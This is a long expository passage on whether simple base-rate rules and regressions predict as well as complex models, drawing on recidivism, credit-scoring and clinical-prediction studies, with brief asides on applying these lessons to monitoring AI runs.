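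But a simple rule doesn't remove the racial disparity in errors. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unequal as COMPAS by the measure that the news organisation ProPublica had used to call COMPAS biased. Whether a score uses two inputs or 28, a single cutoff that predicts well for two groups will usually flag more of the group that police rearrest more often, including people they never rearrest.

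### More information and less feedback

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom develop and study risk tools, objected mainly that the test made the volunteers' job too easy. The descriptions contained almost nothing except known risk factors, while a judge has to deal with victim statements, family circumstances and a lot of irrelevant detail. The volunteers also got feedback after every answer, which judges almost never get. Some volunteers may have looked up what predicts crime to earn the $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy.

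These criticisms bear on whether untrained people can replace a risk tool. They don't affect the two-variable regression, because a bonus can't influence a regression and any statistical model learns from past outcomes. Holsinger and colleagues also object that prediction is only part of a risk tool's job, and this does apply to the regression. Probation officers also use these tools to find problems they can do something about, such as addiction or unemployment, and to check later whether the risk has fallen. The regression uses only age and past convictions, which no treatment programme can change.

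Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the first set of criticisms by experiment. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Only some participants got feedback. The experiments covered four sets of records, with recidivism rates of 48%, 29%, 11% and 9%. Two of the sets came from a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and for these the researchers also varied how much participants knew. Some saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests, while others read about ten risk factors such as employment and drug use.

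The original result held under the original conditions. Participants with feedback were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. The result changed when the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, which 11% of the same defendants had. COMPAS and the regression were each right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, because they predicted far too many violent crimes even though the instructions repeatedly told them the base rate.

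A forecast that nobody will commit a violent crime is also right 89% of the time. This base-rate forecast beat the participants by 6 percentage points when they had feedback and by 29 when they did not. It also matched COMPAS, but the tie doesn't show how well COMPAS ranks people by risk. When an outcome is rare, almost everyone's risk is below 50%, so any sensible predictor gives nearly the same yes-or-no answers as the base-rate forecast.

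The extra information was useful for ranking people by risk. Lin, Jung and colleagues measured what share of the eventual recidivists fell in the half of the group that each method rated riskiest. Random guessing would give about 50%. In the records with a 9% recidivism rate, the share was 58% for participants who saw the ten risk factors, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a regression fitted to the same factors. In the records with a 29% rate, the shares were 57%, 62% and 66%. This second set has only 311 people, about 90 of them recidivists, so the difference between the LSI-R and the regression is about four people.

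When participants saw only the few basic facts, they ranked people about as well as the models did. With the ten factors, the regression's AUROC rose but the participants' did not. This is the best evidence in these studies that two variables are not always enough. The Broward County records contained little besides age and criminal history, so adding variables couldn't help a model much, whereas the LSI-R records contained more useful information. The regression's accuracy hardly changed, though, so researchers who measured only accuracy would have reported another tie.

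### Checklists for judges and the missing outcomes

In *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues proposed a method for making such rules. *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithms that borrow from human psychology, calls it "select-regress-and-round". An analyst selects a few of the most useful features, fits a regression to them, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. A judge can then use the rule as a checklist and add up the points mentally. Because of the flat maximum, rounding the weights usually lowers accuracy only slightly.

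Jung, Goel and colleagues applied the recipe to pretrial release, where a US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A released defendant may, among other risks, fail to appear in court. Their simple rules did better than the judges' decisions and about as well as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all the available features.

The comparison with judges requires knowing whether the people they jailed would have come to court, and nobody knows that. Suppose 1,000 defendants have missed court dates before, and judges detain the 500 who seem least reliable. If 150 of the 500 they release fail to appear, the recorded base rate is 30%. But the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 15%, if every detained person would have appeared, to 65%, if none would have.

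Defendants' ages and records narrow this range only if we assume that detained and released people with the same recorded features carry the same risk. This may be false, because judges also respond to unrecorded things, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Jung, Goel and colleagues used causal inference to estimate the missing outcomes, but the estimates still depend on how much the judges knew that was not in the records. Comparing two predictors on released defendants is safer because it does not require the missing outcomes, but the result holds only for the kind of people judges release.

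The Broward County data have a milder version of the problem. The two-year count leaves out any initial detention, so the data include outcomes for people who spent time in jail first. But someone in jail for part of the two years had less time at risk of rearrest.

### Arrests are not crimes, and one county is one sample

Every accuracy figure for Broward County measures how well a method predicts arrests. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest people who committed none. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 40% in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%. A base-rate table by neighbourhood would show a difference in risk that doesn't exist, and this would improve its Brier score. A learned predictor with more information about where people live could make more use of differences in policing, and so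 beat the table at predicting arrests without being any better at predicting crime.

Re-scoring also lets researchers see the outcomes before they choose a rule. Testing the rule on defendants whose records weren't used to fit it prevents the simplest kind of overfitting. But when many teams use the same 7,214 records, some will find a short rule that does well on those records by luck. The US parole forecasting contest avoided this by hiding the outcomes from entrants.

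Results from other data suggest that the near-tie extends beyond Broward County. Yang, Wong and Coid (2010), in *The efficacy of violence prediction*, combined 28 reports that each tested more than one tool for predicting violence. All nine tools predicted about equally well, at a moderate level. *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) compared models on six types of crime over two time spans. Several interpretable models, some simple enough to write as a table, matched the black-box models and were more accurate than both COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, a pretrial risk tool.

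However, based on its geographic analysis, the same study recommended training a separate model for each place. A court that copied the Broward County table could therefore lose accuracy even if age and prior offences were the right two variables, because the cutoffs and the rates in each cell might differ there. To check, the court would need several years of its own records, including outcomes for the people it had released.

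## Running many algorithms on the same loan data

The court studies compared small rules with one commercial product and a few modest models, so they did not show how well the most flexible learned predictors can do. Lending studies have made a broader comparison since 2003, running dozens of algorithms on the same records of past loans, usually with a scorecard or plain logistic regression as the simple baseline.

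A scorecard gives an applicant points for each category they fall into, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of default. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the points for one feature, a risk estimate on which higher numbers mean a safer borrower. An estimate below 64 earns 1.799 points, one from 71 to 75 earns 0.269, and one of 81 or more earns −1.094. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, so on this feature alone the riskiest group's odds are about 18 times those of the safest.

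A scorecard assigns points to each category of each feature and adds them up. With 23 features and five categories each, it needs 115 entries, while a base-rate table for every combination would need about 12 quadrillion. The scorecard is smaller because a missed payment adds the same number of points regardless of the borrower's other features. Its points usually come from a regression, so it counts as a small learned predictor rather than a base-rate table.

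### Two tournaments, twelve years apart

To compare algorithms, researchers train each one on the same past loans and test it on the same held-out loans, then repeat this with other splits and other lenders' data. Baesens, Van Gestel and colleagues (2003), in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, ran 17 algorithms on eight datasets and scored them on accuracy and AUROC. A neural network performed only slightly better than logistic regression.

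Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) published an update under the same title, comparing 41 algorithms on eight datasets of 690 to 150,000 loans, using six measures. They ranked the algorithms on each dataset and measure, with 1 as the best rank. Logistic regression had an average rank of 19.3, the neural network 18.8 and a random forest 14.8. The best average rank, 8.8, went to an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many models. It was built by selecting models according to how much they improved the combined forecast. Averaging the predictions of all the available models did nearly as well, at 9.4.

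More complex methods did not reliably predict better. Two methods that assembled a different ensemble for each applicant finished 32nd and 41st, well behind logistic regression. Very simple methods also did badly, with the tournament's two single decision trees finishing 38th and 39th. A decision tree sorts loans into groups and can forecast each group's past default rate, so it is a base-rate table whose cells an algorithm chose. On these data, adding up many small effects predicted default much better than dividing borrowers into cells.

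The choice of measure mattered too. On the Brier score alone, logistic regression had an average rank of 13.3, close to the random forest's 12.6 and far better than the neural network's 27.5. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, since an algorithm can drop ten places by scoring a thousandth of a point worse than ten others. Lessmann and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of wrong decisions, assuming that a bad loan costs between 2 and 50 times as much as turning away a good customer. Compared with logistic regression, costs were 3.4% lower for the neural network, 4.8% lower for the winning ensemble, which was the most accurate method, and 5.7% lower for the random forest.

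### Boosted trees, deep networks and pretrained models

The newest methods are pretrained tabular models, neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. To score loan applications, the network takes in past loans and their outcomes alongside the new applications, then makes predictions without further fitting. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods, including several of these models, on 14 default datasets with 1,000 to 532,428 loans each.

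The first two columns of figures below give average results from that tournament, except for the constant forecast's Brier score, which is calculated from the default rates of the 14 datasets. The skill scores use that constant forecast as the reference. The last column is a worked example.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score | Defaults among 80,000 approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
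| Constant forecast | 0.500 | 0.163 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.144 | 0.12 | 11,890 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.136 | 0.17 | 11,330 |
| T2G-Former (best deep network) | 0.749 | 0.131 | 0.19 | 11,090 |
| CatBoost (best boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.133 | 0.18 | 11,070 |
| TabPFN-3 (best pretrained model) | 0.764 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 10,720 |

The example assumes that 100,000 people apply, 20% of them would default, and the lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest risk scores. It also assumes that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, so the AUROC determines how many defaulters the lender approves. Switching from logistic regression to CatBoost avoids about 820 defaults. If each default loses the lender $5,000, the switch saves $4.1 million, plus the interest from the reliable borrowers approved instead. Switching from CatBoost to TabPFN-3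 avoids another 350 defaults, which saves about $1.75 million more.

Logistic regression prevents 78% of the defaults that TabPFN-3 prevents, the kind of share Hand emphasised. But a lender with a large loan book would care more about the 1,170 additional defaults that TabPFN-3 prevents. The gap also looks wider in skill scores than in AUROCs, because TabPFN-3 removes about twice as much of the constant forecast's error as logistic regression does.

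TabPFN-3 had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets and than CatBoost on 13. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues treated differences of up to 0.01 in AUROC as practical ties. They estimated an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 beats logistic regression by more than that margin. The probability that it beats CatBoost by more than the margin was 57%, with the other 43% on a practical tie.

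With samples of 750 loans, the pretrained model TabPFN-3 reached an AUROC of 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. Statistical theory suggests that flexible models should do worst when data are scarce, and CatBoost's lead over logistic regression almost vanished. TabPFN-3 probably kept its lead because it had already learned which patterns are common in tables, so it had less to estimate from the loans. Its lead over CatBoost shrank to 0.009 at 30,000 loans.

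The result was similar when defaults were rare. After the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of loans were bad, CatBoost's AUROC fell to 0.683, below logistic regression's 0.689, while TabPFN-3's was 0.718.

Pretrained models did not always beat conventional ones, however. The original TabPFN scored 0.703, below logistic regression. Its successor, TabPFNv2, scored 0.740 in the credit tournament, below CatBoost. TabPFNv2 had beaten boosted trees in its developers' 2025 tests on general datasets of up to 10,000 rows, but many of the loan datasets were larger than it was built to handle, so the two results don't directly conflict.

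TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 1,420 defaults per 100,000 loans. Logistic regression's predictions were too low by an average of 0.08 points. An ordinary logistic regression matches the default rate of its training loans by construction, as a base-rate table does. A lender could correct TabPFN-3's probabilities afterwards. Without that correction, TabPFN-3 forecasts total losses less accurately than logistic regression, even though it is better at ranking loans by risk.

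### The FICO challenge and richer data

In 2018, FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, invited researchers to build explainable models of loan default. It supplied about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on people's homes, with 23 features each. About half the borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

Chen and colleagues' model, which earned a FICO recognition award, groups related features, scores each group with a small scorecard and combines the results. Its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.805 for a single large scorecard and 0.800 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, given the same categories. These results varied by about 0.025 between test samples, so the differences are too small to rank the models.

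A simpler entry won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes it as two rules with three conditions each, with 72% accuracy against about 74% for the best model. But a yes-or-no rule can't rank people within the same group. When half the borrowers default, its AUROC roughly equals its accuracy, so 0.72 is a fairer figure to compare with the scorecard's 0.805.

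Data preparation explains much of this near-tie. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.771 on the original numbers and 0.801 after Chen and colleagues sorted them into categories. The categories let risk rise in steps instead of along a straight line, and they separate missing values, which the original data recorded as −7, −8 or −9. This 0.030 improvement is almost as large as the 0.035 gap between logistic regression and CatBoost in the 2026 tournament, where logistic regression used rescaled numbers. A carefully built scorecard might therefore have closed part of that gap.

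The FICO features were also summaries of a borrower's history, and one was itself a combined risk estimate. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an early account of Chen and colleagues' entry, observes that most algorithms perform almost equally well when each feature is meaningful on its own. A simple model that uses such features benefits from the work that went into making them.

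Complex models can gain more when that work remains to be done, or when features interact. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) reports that deep networks did substantially better than logistic regression, and that combining a deep network with boosted trees did better still. It attributes this to default depending on complicated interactions, which a plain regression misses. The other machine learning methods also clearly beat logistic regression, so depth may matter less than the ability to represent interactions.

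PRAGMA, a model from the financial company Revolut, learns from raw histories of banking events. According to Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, Revolut reports strong relative improvements on its internal credit-scoring and fraud tasks. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain a scorecard could get from a few good summaries of the same histories. For predicting AI failures, the equivalent of a banking history is the full log of a run.

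### Missing outcomes

Lenders have the same problem of missing outcomes as pretrial judges, because they see repayment only on the loans they make. Most tournaments therefore test algorithms on applicants whom an earlier scorecard or loan officer approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect with rare data from a company making small loans in Spain, which had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants approved in the usual way. A base rate from ordinary past loans would have been 27 percentage points too low for applicants as a whole.

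Selection can also distort how risky a feature looks. Suppose a lender rejects almost everyone with a recent missed payment, except a few with unusually secure jobs. Missed payments will then look fairly harmless in the loan records, and both a table of base rates and a learned predictor will underestimate the risk for other applicants who recently missed one. A team that blocks the AI runs it considers risky has the same problem, because its data won't show how those runs would have turned out.

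In a simulation where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every outcome, testing a scorecard only on accepted loans suggested that 1.4% of its future approvals would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. They then included rejected applicants in the test by repeatedly drawing possible outcomes for them from estimated risks and averaging the results. This cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9. The method depends on the estimated risks, but even poor estimates worked better than leaving the rejected applicants out. On the Spanish data, using the method to decide how many people to approve raised estimated profit by about 8%, while using rejected applicants to improve the scorecard itself had only modest potential.

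### Small data, uneven tuning and random splits

Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 48 earlier comparisons and found that each used 1.9 datasets on average. Nine used two datasets averaging 845 loans, which matches the average size of the familiar Australian (690 records) and German (1,000 records) credit datasets. The German set contains only 300 defaults, so sampling error alone can move an AUROC near 0.78 by about 0.03 in either direction. Comparing two methods on the same loans is more precise, but heavy reuse of the data creates a risk that a method will win by chance, as with the Broward County records. The 2026 tournament also uses the German data.

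Results also depend on how much effort researchers put into tuning each method. Lessmann and colleagues tried 171 configurations of the neural network and one of ordinary logistic regression. They warn that inventors of a new method know it better than its rivals and may tune it harder, which is one reason to fix the tuning plan in advance. The choice of program within a family also matters. In the 2026 tournament, XGBoost scored 0.725 and CatBoost 0.750, although both are boosted trees and both had 20 tuning attempts per split. Researchers who used only XGBoost to represent complex models would have found a lead of 0.010 over logistic regression, less than a third of CatBoost's lead.

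Both the 2015 and 2026 tournaments split loans into training and test data at random, so the training data could include loans from the same months as the test data, or even later ones. A working scorecard, however, must predict what happens to people who apply after its training data end. Random splits can't reveal the kind of drift that erased nearly all of the decision tree's lead on Hand's British loan data. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues call for future benchmarks to test algorithms on later periods and on whole institutions left out of the training data.

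## Clinical prediction: systematic reviews and tests at new hospitals

Medical researchers already run the kind of test that Baesens, Goethals and colleagues wanted for lending. In this test, called external validation, they try a finished model on data from people, places or periods not used to build it. Medicine also has enough published comparisons for systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study that tried two kinds of method on the same patients, then average the differences. A review can cover dozens of diseases, but mistakes in the original studies carry over into its results. External validation avoids many of those mistakes because nobody can tune a finished model to the new patients, but each test covers only the models and hospitals included in it.

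### Machine learning against logistic regression

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, screened 927 articles from 2016 and 2017 and kept 71 that used both logistic regression and machine learning on patients' records. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. They found 282 comparisons with usable AUROCs in 58 of the papers.

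They checked each comparison for five kinds of bias. The validation could be unsound or unclear. The two methods could also differ in which inputs they received, whether those inputs had been screened beforehand, how continuous measurements such as age were handled, or whether a correction was made for a rare outcome. A comparison counted as low-risk only if it had none of these problems.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUROC), with 95% interval | Machine learning's AUROC if regression scores 0.75 |
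|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 |

The logit of an AUROC A is ln(A/(1 − A)), and the last column converts each lead back to the AUROC scale. The whole apparent advantage came from the comparisons at high risk of bias. The most common problem was validation, which was unclear or potentially biased for at least one algorithm in 48 of the 71 studies, often because the researchers had tuned settings or selected variables on all the data, including the test patients. This leakage probably helps flexible methods most, since they have more settings that can fit the test patients by chance.

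The low-risk result does not prove a tie. In the 2026 lending tournament, CatBoost beat logistic regression by about 0.18 on the logit scale, and a lead of that size would just fit inside the interval here. The machine learning average also includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other algorithms, as they had in lending. On the other hand, few studies built their regressions carefully, and only seven checked whether an input such as age had a nonlinear effect.

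The review compared only how well the methods ranked cases, because 56 of the studies did not address calibration. It also provides little evidence about base-rate tables, since its simple method was a regression that typically had 19 candidate inputs.

### Later reviews

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show that the result depends heavily on what machine learning is compared with. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* and Nayebirad's *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* compared it with logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, on stroke treatment, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on stomach cancer surgery, also used regression models for comparison. *Gastric cancer survival prediction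 using artificial intelligence models* and *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) mainly used staging systems and risk scores that doctors already had.

| What the models predicted | Simple method | Machine learning's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Logistic regression | 0.01, not significant |
| Death or complications after a coronary artery procedure | Logistic regression | 0.04 to 0.10, none significant |
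| Poor recovery after surgeons reopen a blocked brain artery | Regression | −0.02, a descriptive comparison |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | Regression | 0.07, borderline |
| Survival with stomach cancer | Mostly cancer stage | 0.04, significant |
| Blocked coronary arteries | Mostly older risk scores | 0.09, significant |

Machine learning clearly outperformed only the staging systems and older scores. In the coronary review, two of the 12 "machine learning" models that Guo and colleagues pooled were logistic regressions, so part of the advantage must come from fitting a new model to recent patients. They also averaged the AUROC for each algorithm across the studies that used it, and got 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.81 for random forests and 0.82 for XGBoost.

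They also took the best machine learning model from each study that tried several, which inflates the lead. If five equally good algorithms each have an independent measurement error of about 0.02, the best of them will look about 0.023 better than it is. Christodoulou and colleagues averaged good and bad algorithms, which errs in the opposite direction.

Averages across separate studies are even less reliable. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) finds typical AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees in the clinical literature. It warns that these figures can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because the disease, sample size, inputs and validation method all differ between studies.

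Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that neither machine learning nor logistic regression is best everywhere. Clinical tables tend to suit regression because they are often small and noisy, with a few inputs that doctors already know to matter. They cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression. Events are patients who had the outcome, so even a large data set has few of them when the outcome is rare.

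### Each person's usual mood

If most studies in a field use a weak baseline, a review of those studies can't correct the problem. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, examined studies that predicted people's daily stress or mood from phones and other sensors. About 77% of the studies did not compare the model with a personal baseline, which always predicts each person's own usual state. Many instead used a population baseline, which predicts the same state for everyone.

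A model with no skill can look good against a population baseline, as happened with the pooled rate for Hamill and Juras's two islands. If Ana feels stressed on 90% of days and Ben on 10%, a single forecast for both is wrong half the time, so a model with a 12% error rate looks excellent. That model is still worse than always predicting stress for Ana and never for Ben, which is wrong on only 10% of days. A monitor of AI runs can likewise look accurate by identifying which tasks usually fail.

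DeMasi and colleagues tested this on two public data sets, one with 15 students and the other with 31 members of a university community and their families. Their models used location data, such as how much of the day a person spent at home. For happiness, the personal baseline was wrong on 16.5% of days and the model on 18.7%. For stress, the model reduced the error from 29.2% to 29.1% in one data set and from 25.2% to 23.4% in the other, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance. In some data, each person's average explained over 80% of the variation in mood across the group.

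DeMasi and colleagues propose reporting "user lift", the personal baseline's error minus the model's error, for each person. It was slightly negative in all three tests where the model predicted a level of stress or happiness instead of a yes or no. But they calculated each person's average from all their days, including the one to be predicted, while the models predicted each day without seeing it. With 30 days per person, the study's minimum, leaving out the predicted day would raise the average's typical error by about 3%. On the students' stress scale, the error would rise from 0.75 to 0.78, the same as the model's. The models therefore probably did about as well as the personal average.

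*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports similar results from seven health-app data sets. The best simple forecast was the person's last answer in four of them and the average of their past answers in the other three. These forecasts sometimes matched or beat untuned machine learning models. A personal baseline needs past answers, so it can't be used for someone who has just installed the app. DeMasi and colleagues add that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day than the mostly healthy participants in their study, which would leave more for a model to predict.

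### Twenty-two COVID-19 models at one hospital

Even simple models can be less accurate for people whose data wasn't used to build them. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* pooled tests of a stroke score from the Framingham heart study and found an AUROC of 0.714. Excluding the people whose data had been used to build the score lowered the AUROC to 0.667. The AUROC of another simple score barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.701.

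To test a model at a new hospital, researchers need its exact formula and the measurements it uses. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, found 37 studies with models that might predict how COVID-19 patients would fare. They could rebuild 22 models from 19 of the studies. The rest had unpublished parameters or needed tests such as CT scans, which the hospital did not give every patient.

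They applied the 22 models to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Of these, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen. They also compared the models with single measurements taken at admission.

| Predictor | Outcome | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, a general hospital warning score | Deterioration within a day | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) |
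| Best model made for COVID-19 | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| REMS, a general emergency score | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| Weakest model | Deterioration within 10 days | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) |

Before the analysis, Gupta and colleagues chose five single measurements on clinical grounds, so they were not searching hundreds of variables for one that happened to predict well by chance. The COVID-19 models that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated, and one overstated the odds of deterioration by a factor of about 70.

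To find out whether any model would lead to better decisions, they used net benefit. This measure counts true alarms and subtracts false ones, after weighting the false alarms by how much they matter:

Net benefit = (true alarms ÷ patients) − (false alarms ÷ patients) × odds at the threshold

The threshold is the risk at which doctors would act. Suppose 30 of 100 new patients will deteriorate, and doctors would accept four unnecessary transfers to close monitoring for each necessary one. The threshold is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so each false alarm cancels a quarter of the benefit of one necessary transfer.

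Monitoring nobody has a net benefit of 0, and monitoring everyone has a net benefit of 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.125. If a model flags 50 patients, 25 of them correctly, its net benefit is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If a cutoff on oxygen saturation flags 45 patients, 24 of them correctly, its net benefit is also 0.24 − 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The model finds one more patient but raises four more false alarms, which the doctors consider an even trade.

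The same formula applies to the 1,000 AI runs in the earlier example, where checking is worthwhile above a risk of one third and a false alarm counts half as much as a caught failure. Checking only the long tasks has a net benefit of 0.125, equivalent to catching 125 failures with no false alarms. Each of these saves two units after accounting for the check, so the total saving is 250 units, as before.

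No COVID-19 model had a consistently higher net benefit than the best single measurement across thresholds from 0 to 50%. The comparison favored the models, because Gupta and colleagues first adjusted all the probabilities to fit the London patients. A hospital using the published formulas would have gotten poorly calibrated probabilities.

This is strong evidence against those models at that hospital, but weak evidence about complex models in general. Thirteen of the 22 were point scores, and nearly all the others were logistic regressions. The only model based on boosted trees had been simplified to a point score, and its AUROC was 0.58. All the models made for COVID-19 were also developed on single-centre data. A later score called 4C, from a large research collaboration, had an AUROC of 0.767 in its original validation, according to *Development and external validation of prognostic models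 for COVID-19*. Age alone did about as well in London, but the patients were different, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Simple formulas have a longer record at new hospitals partly because they are easier for outsiders to test. *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* found that only four of 17 studies gave enough information to calculate a patient's risk exactly, and that most machine learning models came without code or a usable file. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* counted 162 models. Of the 94 with usable information on validation, only 21 had been tested externally.

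### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to US hospitals, released a logistic regression that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

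Part of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. Epic had defined it using billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the warning may add nothing to what the doctor knows.

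Tests at more hospitals gave widely varying results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled cohorts with a combined size of 922,754 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than sampling error. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Hospitals therefore could not have relied on each other's test results, whether good or bad.

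Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, after each system had begun using the new one.

| Measure, range across the four systems | First version | Second version |
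|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row uses the cutoff at which each model catches 60% of sepsis cases. The new model did better at every system and every cutoff, which is the best evidence here for a complex model working across several hospitals. The comparison doesn't show how much the trees contributed, because Epic also added local tuning and addressed design faults in the first version. The test also didn't include a base-rate table, such as one by age and time since arrival. Differences between hospitals mattered about as much as the upgrade, since the old model's best AUROC was higher than the new model's worst.

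The new model still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The results also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because Epic considers the early scores unreliable. In these cases, patients met the criteria during their first hour without a blood count. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

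### Adjusting a model to a new hospital

The new Epic model needed a cutoff score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60% of sepsis cases. When the same score corresponds to different risks at different hospitals, a hospital can recalibrate by keeping the model's ranking and refitting the conversion from scores to probabilities on its own patients.

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) studied how much local data this takes. He compared pretrained tabular models with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. One of the models was TabPFN-3.5, a successor to the model that led the 2026 lending tournament. Its calibration matched the regression's, within a margin fixed in advance, in 44 of 48 main scenarios. It was better calibrated in the other four, which all had only 200 training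 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them. However, the margin was so wide that in 12 scenarios even perfect forecasts would only have counted as a match.

On real clinical data, no model stayed calibrated when the outcome was more or less common in the new population than in the old one. Recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed this. In the simulation, recalibrating on only 100 patients could make calibration worse. In one scenario where 10% of patients had the outcome, it raised TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, because the sample included only about ten patients with the outcome.

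### Images, signals and dense records

The case for complex models is strongest where the data don't start out as a table. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that made predictions for individual images or signals, so their result doesn't cover them. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for medical images and text. Sepsis models that draw on a stream of hospital records also do well, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the AUROCs reported for several of them are generally higher than Epic's.

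The coronary artery review gives some evidence that such advantages can persist at new sites. In studies with external validation, machine learning outperformed the traditional approaches by 0.10, about the same as in the other studies, although the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.21. The lead was 0.04 (interval 0.01 to 0.07) for models that used images and 0.06 for models that used signals such as heart tracings, but the interval for the signal models included zero. Surprisingly, the largest lead, 0.13, came from models with ordinary clinical inputs, which suggests that some of the old scores were easy to beat.

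An image model can also outperform an older score because it uses a scan that the score never included. The hospital benefits either way. But to find out whether the hospital needs the complex model, researchers would have to compare it with a simple one that uses radiologists' coded findings from the same scans, much like the coded biopsies Dawes described.

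## Prospective tests: contests with hidden outcomes and a school warning system

In the hospital tests, nobody could tune the finished models to the new patients, but the researchers who chose the baselines and measures could usually see how those patients had fared. A prediction contest prevents researchers from making those choices after seeing the outcomes. The organiser publishes the features of every case but the outcomes of only some. Entrants submit forecasts for the rest, and the organiser scores them with a measure announced in advance. A registered protocol sets similar restrictions but relies on researchers to follow them.

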